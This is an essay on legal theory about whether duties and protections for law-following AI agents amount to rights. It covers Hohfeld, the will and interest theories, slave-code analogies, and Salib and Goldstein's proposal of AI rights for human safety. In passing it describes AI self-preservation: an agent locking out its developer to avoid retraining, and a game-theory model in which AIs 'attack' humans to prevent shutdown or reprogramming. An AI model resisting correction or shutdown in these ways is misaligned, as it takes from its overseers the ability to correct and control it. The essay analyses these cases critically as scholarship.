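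The Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the 2027 defence bill in June 2026 with new rules for autonomous weapons and military AI. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), systems would have to comply with international law and the law of armed conflict. Human operators would have to be able to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control. The defence department would record failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

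The duty to comply with the law comes close to what O'Keefe and colleagues want, but the Association's account mentions no rule about a system that refuses an order. An officer could use the manual controls to stop a system that was about to attack civilians, or to carry out an attack that the system had refused to make. Congress could keep the controls and still discourage the second use by requiring that every override following a refusal be recorded and reported to someone outside the chain of command.

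## Do these protections amount to rights held by the AI?

Most of these protections do not amount to rights held by the AI. A rule against retraining an agent for refusing an unlawful order imposes a duty that the company can owe to the public rather than to the agent. If an unlawful order does not bind the agent, lawyers would often call that a right, though only in a loose sense. The best candidate for a right held by the AI is a chance to respond when someone accuses it of breaking the law. These conclusions depend on what a right is, which legal philosophers dispute.

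### What makes something a right?

Hohfeld defines a right in the strict sense as a claim, which means that someone owes the holder a duty. Lawyers often use "right" more broadly to include privileges, powers and immunities. The strict definition doesn't identify the holder when a statute imposes a duty without saying to whom it is owed. Two theories propose ways to identify the holder in such cases.

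Under the will theory, a right belongs to whoever controls the corresponding duty. Kurki's *Legal Personhood* (2023) gives the example of Maria, who owes money to Ali. Ali has a right because he can demand payment or waive the debt. Many will theorists conclude that animals have no rights, since they cannot demand or waive the performance of a duty.

Under the interest theory, the holder of a right is someone whose interests the duty serves. Ali has a right on this view too, because getting paid is normally good for him. Animals that feel pain can also hold rights, since they have an interest in not suffering.

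The interest theory has several versions. In Joseph Raz's version, from *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), someone has a right when an aspect of their well-being is a sufficient reason for holding others to a duty. In Kramer's version, having a right depends on whether the duty in fact protects something that is typically good for a being of that kind, whatever the reason for the duty.

Suppose a legislature forbids people to injure guard dogs, purely to protect the owners' property. On Raz's theory, the dog has no right under this law, because its well-being is not the reason for the duty. On Kramer's, it may have one, because the law does protect the dog from injury.

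Kramer's version could produce far too many right-holders, because most duties benefit many people. He limits it with a test from Jeremy Bentham. Roughly, someone holds a right only if proof that they suffered the relevant harm is enough to prove a breach. If Ali shows that Maria did not pay him what she owed, he has shown that she broke her duty. Ali's landlord may also go unpaid as a result, but proof of the landlord's loss would not be enough to show that Maria broke her duty.

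### Five protections under these tests

The table assumes that lawmakers have made the AI a legal actor.

| Protection | A claim (strict sense)? | A right in the broad sense? | Will theory | Interest theory (Raz) | Interest theory (Kramer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The unlawful order does not bind the AI. | No, it is an immunity. | Yes, if lawful orders would bind the AI | No | No | No |
| The AI is free, as against its principal, to disobey. | No, it is a privilege. | Yes | No | No | No |
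| An anti-tampering rule protects its refusals. | No, if the duty is to the public | No, for the same reason | No, because officials enforce the duty | No, because the reason is public safety | Only if tampering harms an interest of the AI |
| An anti-retaliation rule makes the AI the party wronged. | Yes | Yes | Only if the AI can enforce or waive the duty | Only if the AI's own good justifies the duty | Only if retaliation harms an interest of the AI |
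| An accused AI gets a hearing or a defence. | A hearing, if the court owes it to the AI | Yes | Only if the AI can decide whether to use it | Only if the AI's own good justifies it | Only if an unfair trial harms an interest of the AI |

**The order does not bind.** The company's lack of power to bind the agent is a legal disability. Since nobody owes the agent a duty that it could control or benefit from, both theories give the same answer as the strict test. But people also call immunities rights. For example, the US Constitution's ban on retroactive criminal laws limits legislatures' power. An AI agent would have this kind of immunity only if its principal's lawful orders could bind it.

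The agent's freedom to disobey can be called a right even though the agent has to refuse, just as Australians have a right to vote even though they must vote in federal elections. But an Australian voter also has a claim that officials not turn them away from the polling station. The agent's privilege comes with no such claim, so the company wrongs nobody by taking the agent off the job.

The anti-tampering rule serves the public, like the rule that protects catalytic converters. A converter has no interests, so it has no rights under any version of the interest theory. Raz and Kramer could disagree about whether the rule gives an AI agent rights if weakening the agent's refusals turned out to be bad for the agent itself.

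Suppose an anti-retaliation statute provides that a company owes its AI agent a duty not to retrain it for refusing an unlawful order. This wording meets Hohfeld's strict test for a claim, but scholars disagree about whether a legislature can create a claim-holder just by naming one.

*The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences* (Kurki, 2019) argues that an AI usually can't hold rights, because an entity normally needs "ultimate value" to hold claims, meaning that its good matters for its own sake. Rivers and religious idols lack this value, so a legislature cannot make them holders of claims by declaring them legal persons. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets et al., 2025) disagrees, treating personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that communities assign, and can divide up, to solve practical problems. New Zealand, for example, made the Whanganui River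 a legal person in 2017 without supposing that the river was conscious.

This dispute has limited practical consequences. Even if the agent has no interests, a duty owed to the public would forbid the same retraining. Either way, a human or an official would probably have to bring the case.

Kurki allows one exception that might matter for AI. If a foundation exists to preserve an old manuscript and an AI does all of its work, the AI can hold claims as the foundation's administrator, because humans set the goal it serves. If the foundation replaces the AI after five years, the old AI loses those claims, since they belong to the role. The exception doesn't help a bookkeeping agent against its own company, because the company sets the agent's goals. But if lawmakers appointed an AI to audit companies, it might hold claims against those companies in that role, such as a claim to see their ledgers.

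### Can an entity have duties and no rights?

O'Keefe and colleagues think these protections amount to rights held by the AI, and their category of legal actor depends on this. Whether a legal actor is also a legal person depends partly on the definition of a legal person. Under one common definition, anything with a legal right or a legal duty is a legal person, so a single duty would make the bookkeeping agent a legal person. Another definition requires both a right and a duty.

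Kurki rejects both definitions. On his account, legal persons hold a large bundle of rights and duties. The law protects their lives and bodies, they can own property and sue, and nobody can own them. An entity can hold a few rights and still be far from legal personhood, as animals are under cruelty laws. So would an AI agent that a company owns, even if it had some duties and perhaps a right to a hearing. Someone who opposes legal personhood for AI could therefore accept such a right.

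In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado finds existing entities that have duties without being legal persons. In Spain, the flat owners in a building form a community that has its own tax number and can be sued or fined in its own name. A British authorised unit trust, a kind of investment fund, holds its own assets, and claimants can sue it through its manager or trustee. The trust needs the regulator's approval before it can start operating, and Hernandez Delgado would extend this requirement to AI agents.

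Both examples show that a legal system can impose duties on something without making it a person. They are weaker evidence that it can do so without granting any rights, because these entities have assets and somebody can appear in court for them. Their members or investors also gain when the entity does well and lose when it pays a fine, whereas an AI bookkeeping agent has no members or investors of its own.

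### The objection from slave codes

Slavery is the closest historical precedent for duties without rights. O'Keefe and colleagues call it "the troublesome historical exception" and agree with a scholar who wrote that slave codes "should not serve as a model for, really, anything".

Rejecting the codes as a model doesn't fully answer the objection. Slave law treated people as able to understand commands and punished them for disobedience, but denied that this ability entitled them to anything. O'Keefe and colleagues themselves suggest why this legal category disappeared. Since abolition, the law has recognised that all natural beings who respond to legal reasoning, which means all humans, should have rights. If the ability to follow the law entitles humans to rights, it also entitles an AI that has this ability. According to *Tool or Colleague*, an essay that argues against AI personhood,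 the legal scholar Lawrence Solum found in an early article on the subject that rejecting such personhood felt "akin to American slave owners" denying constitutional rights to slaves.

The best reply to the comparison with slavery is that slavery was monstrous because of what it did to people, who could suffer and had lives of their own to lead. Humans who can follow the law always have such interests. But an AI might be able to read a tax statute and apply it correctly even though nothing could go well or badly for it, and requiring it to obey the statute would then wrong nobody.

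This reply seems right, but it depends on the assumption that AI agents have no interests. O'Keefe and colleagues say in a footnote that they are not suggesting an AI could never have interests that the law ought to protect.

Kurki also disputes the history. Enslaved people in the United States before the Civil War had a few legal rights, including a right to appeal criminal convictions. These rights did very little to make the system less cruel, but they suggest that even slave law gave some rights to the people on whom it imposed duties, and that trying someone for a crime tends to involve giving them some procedural protection.

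### Would rights stay optional?

O'Keefe welcomes the option to add rights later, because it is unclear whether AI systems should have them. In the longer article, he and his colleagues are less confident that society could go on withholding rights. They write that once AI agents are important in the economy, social life and law, there may be "a strong temptation" to grant them rights.

A court might also feel some of that pressure. In 2014 a New York court refused to treat a chimpanzee as a legal person, partly because chimpanzees cannot bear legal duties. That reason would not apply to an AI agent with legal duties. Anyone firmly against AI rights therefore has a reason to prefer the Fictive Approach, under which a court only asks whether a human who did the same thing would have broken the law.

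### A hearing for an accused AI

Some participants in the 2025 workshop on law-following AI, including the legal scholars Mihailis Diamantis and Claire Boine, argued that a court could not fairly decide whether an AI had broken a duty unless the AI had some rights. These might include procedural rights, such as the rights to a lawyer and an appeal, and substantive rights that give the AI a defence. The organisers, who include O'Keefe, write in Lawfare's proceedings that "this seems correct", though they think AI agents could still have many fewer rights than most legal persons.

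Suppose the tax authority accuses a bookkeeping agent of falsifying an invoice and asks a court to ban the model from accounting work, but the agent had relied on a false completion date that the finance director typed into the job record. The company may not want to tell the court this, because the evidence incriminates its director. The developer has a reason to defend its product but might settle quietly to keep a large customer. An independent advocate would make the right outcome more likely.

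The right to that advocate need not belong to the AI. In maritime law, as Leibo and colleagues explain, a claimant can sue a ship itself, and a court can have the ship seized and sold if the owners do not appear and satisfy the claim. The owners have the chance to defend the ship. Lawmakers could similarly let the developer, the company and a public advocate contest a charge against an AI agent. Each would have their own right to a hearing, so the agent would not need one.

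Diamantis and Boine are right that the court needs fair procedures, but their reasons justify having those procedures more strongly than extending them to the AI. We give people a hearing partly because convicting them unfairly would wrong them. If an AI has no interests, the main reason left is accuracy. A mistaken ruling would take a sound agent out of use and leave the director's fraud undiscovered, but lawyers for other parties can raise those concerns just as well as a lawyer for the AI could.

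Defences are harder to assign to someone else, because they concern what the AI itself was allowed to do. A clinic's AI agent might give an unconscious patient's allergy records to an ambulance crew without the consent that a privacy law requires. A human receptionist who did the same might be able to plead necessity. If a court could not consider that plea from the AI, the AI's duty would be stricter than the receptionist's, and the next agent might withhold the records. Lawmakers should allow the defence, and they can do so by writing an exception into the duty. The AI would then have a privilege to share the records in an emergency. This privilege is a right in the broad sense, but recognising it does not settle whether the AI has interests.

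Self-defence is different because it usually depends on the accused having an interest of their own that the law protects, such as freedom from bodily injury. An AI agent with no protected interests could not plead self-defence after locking its developer out to avoid retraining. Lawmakers who want developers to be able to correct their agents should therefore choose which defences to give the agents, rather than copy the whole human list.

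### Does the legal actor shield developers?

Other workshop participants thought the proposal went too far. They repeatedly worried that talk of an AI's duties would draw attention away from the people who built it. The proceedings quote the researcher Daniel Leufer's warning that describing AI as an agent "masks the human agency" behind it.

O'Keefe and colleagues reply that calling AI agents a new kind of actor accurately describes what developers create and direct. The developers and principals would also have duties. If a bookkeeping agent forges an invoice, for example, the agent's breach would be part of the case against the company and would not replace it.

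This is a fair answer if the agent has duties but no money, but the worry is much more serious if it has its own funds. Hernandez Delgado suggests that courts could take fines and damages from a pool of assets set aside for the agent, such as a prepaid computing budget, instead of from the company that manages the agent. Suppose the pool contains $50,000 and the agent's forged invoices cost a supplier $2 million. Unless the company is also liable, the supplier loses $1.95 million.

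Roman slave owners had a similar advantage. An owner could let a slave trade with a fund called a *peculium*. Kurki explains that the owner was liable to the slave's creditors only up to the value of the fund. Because the limited fund, not the agent's duty, lets the company escape full liability, lawmakers who give an AI agent its own assets should keep the company and the developer liable for the whole loss.

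### Private rights for the sake of human safety

The most ambitious case for AI rights is based on human safety rather than on what AI systems deserve. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), Peter Salib, a law professor, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, argue that AI systems should be able to make contracts, hold property and sue in tort, as companies can, because these rights would make a catastrophic conflict between humans and AIs less likely.

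Salib and Goldstein consider AI systems that are about as capable as humans and have goals that humans do not share. Under current law, the owner of such a system may switch it off or reprogram it. The owner has good reason to do so, and the AI has good reason to prevent it. Salib and Goldstein model this as a two-player game with invented payoffs.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
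| **AIs attack** | 1,000 each | AIs get 5,000, humans get 0 |
| **AIs leave humans alone** | AIs get 0, humans get 5,000 | 3,000 each |

"Attack" here includes shutting an AI down or retraining it. Each side does better by attacking, getting 1,000 rather than 0 if the other side attacks and 5,000 rather than 3,000 if it doesn't. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although they could have had 3,000 each.

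Salib and Goldstein argue that threatening AIs with penalties would not help much, because an AI that already expects deletion has nothing more to lose. They also doubt that a right against deletion or reprogramming would be enough. With such a right, humans might still make AIs work for them but treat them somewhat better, and the AIs might obey. This arrangement is stable only if the AIs get more than their payoff of 1,000 from fighting and the humans get more than their payoff of 3,000 from leaving the AIs alone. The total must therefore be more than 4,000. A total of 5,000 could be split into 1,500 for the AIs and 3,500 for the humans, but 3,999 would be too little. AIs also might not trust the promise, since humans would have to give something up every day to keep it.

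Trade is different because both sides gain from it. An AI might give humans a cancer treatment in return for computing power, and both would want to trade again. Over time, peace could become worth more to each side than winning a conflict. Peace would still not be guaranteed, since each side would do best to attack if it expected the other to. Salib and Goldstein think granting AIs rights early would help reassure them.

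Letting AI systems with their own goals grow rich is dangerous, because they could spend the money on weapons or political influence. Salib and Goldstein accept that their proposal could make an eventual conflict worse. They would reduce the danger by also giving AIs duties, such as a duty not to increase their own capabilities without human oversight. An AI with property would have something to lose, so a court could fine it.

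In their view, rights come first and make duties enforceable, whereas O'Keefe and colleagues start with duties and leave rights for later. The two views rest on different assumptions about the AI. A law-following agent obeys because its developer built it to, so it doesn't need to fear a fine. If developers can't build such agents reliably, penalties matter more, and so does the AI having something that a penalty can take away. The workshop's organisers therefore describe private rights for AI as a possible alternative in case law-following AI does not arrive in time.

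Gabriel Weil, another law professor, has drafted a scheme that would reward an AI without giving it rights, according to Hernandez Delgado. The company would promise a trusted human that it will provide some benefit, such as extra computing time, if the AI meets agreed standards. The human could enforce that promise in court, and would make the AI a non-binding promise to pass the benefit on. The AI would have no claim against anyone, even if the human failed to pass the benefit on, so Salib and Goldstein's problem of trust would return.

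### A right that the AI could sell

If AI agents could make contracts, the bookkeeping agent might bargain for the company's promise not to retrain it for refusing unlawful orders. The agent would then have a claim in Hohfeld's strict sense. It would also have a right under the will theory, because it could enforce the promise or release the company from it.

The agent's power to release the company from its duty is a problem for everyone else. The company could offer the agent more computing power if it consented to the retraining. If the agent accepted, the company would get a bookkeeper that backdates invoices, and the tax authority would lose a safeguard without having a say in the deal.

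A duty to the public avoids this problem, since neither the company nor the agent can waive it. Lawmakers who accepted all of Salib and Goldstein's proposals would still need an anti-tampering rule that the agent could not waive. On the will theory, the most dependable protection for a refusal is therefore not a right held by the AI.

### If AI systems had interests of their own

Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths*, distinguishes instrumental from inherent reasons for making something a legal person. Instrumental reasons concern what the status would do for others, such as making it clear whom to hold accountable, while inherent reasons concern the entity's own moral worth. He concludes that neither kind is yet sufficient for AI. Salib and Goldstein's reasons are instrumental, as are those for an anti-tampering rule. Evidence that AI systems have interests would supply an inherent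 reason.

Kurki imagines a society that comes to believe its household robots feel pain and passes a Robot Welfare Act against gratuitous cruelty. If the robots have ultimate value, they hold rights under the interest theory. They are still not legal persons, because people can own them and switch them off.

Suppose researchers found good evidence that retraining is bad for the bookkeeping agent. On Kramer's version of the interest theory, an anti-tampering rule already in force might turn out to give the agent a claim, even though lawmakers had only the public in mind. On Raz's version it would not, unless the agent's well-being was also a sufficient reason for the duty. Under the will theory, the agent would still have no claim until it, or perhaps someone acting for it, could control the duty.

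But such a discovery would not necessarily strengthen the protection of refusals. If retraining hurts the agent, it presumably hurts just as much when the company corrects a mistake, such as refusing honest invoices because they are dated on a Sunday, as when it removes a refusal to commit fraud. A rule for the agent's benefit would have to cover both cases, and would also cover an agent that had never refused anything. It would be more likely to limit how companies retrain their agents than their reasons for doing so. If a conflict between its orders and the law distressed the agent, tampering that removed its refusals might even serve its interests.

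If an AI could be wronged, the slave-code objection would become much harder to answer, because the best reply to it assumes that imposing duties on an AI without giving it rights wrongs nobody. But people would still need to be able to correct a dangerous AI, and a strong right against retraining could prevent that.

Lawmakers may have to decide without knowing whether AI systems have interests. Salib and Goldstein point out that philosophers disagree about whether consciousness is enough for moral standing or whether a being must also feel pleasure or pain, and that scientists have competing theories of what makes anything conscious. A legislature that guessed wrong might ignore real suffering or restrict useful repairs to protect something that cannot suffer.

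It would be sensible to put the two concerns in separate laws. One law could forbid companies from weakening an agent's refusal to break the law, and it could be passed before philosophers settle whether AI systems have moral status. If the evidence ever justified it, a second law could restrict cruel treatment of AI systems, whether or not they had refused an order.
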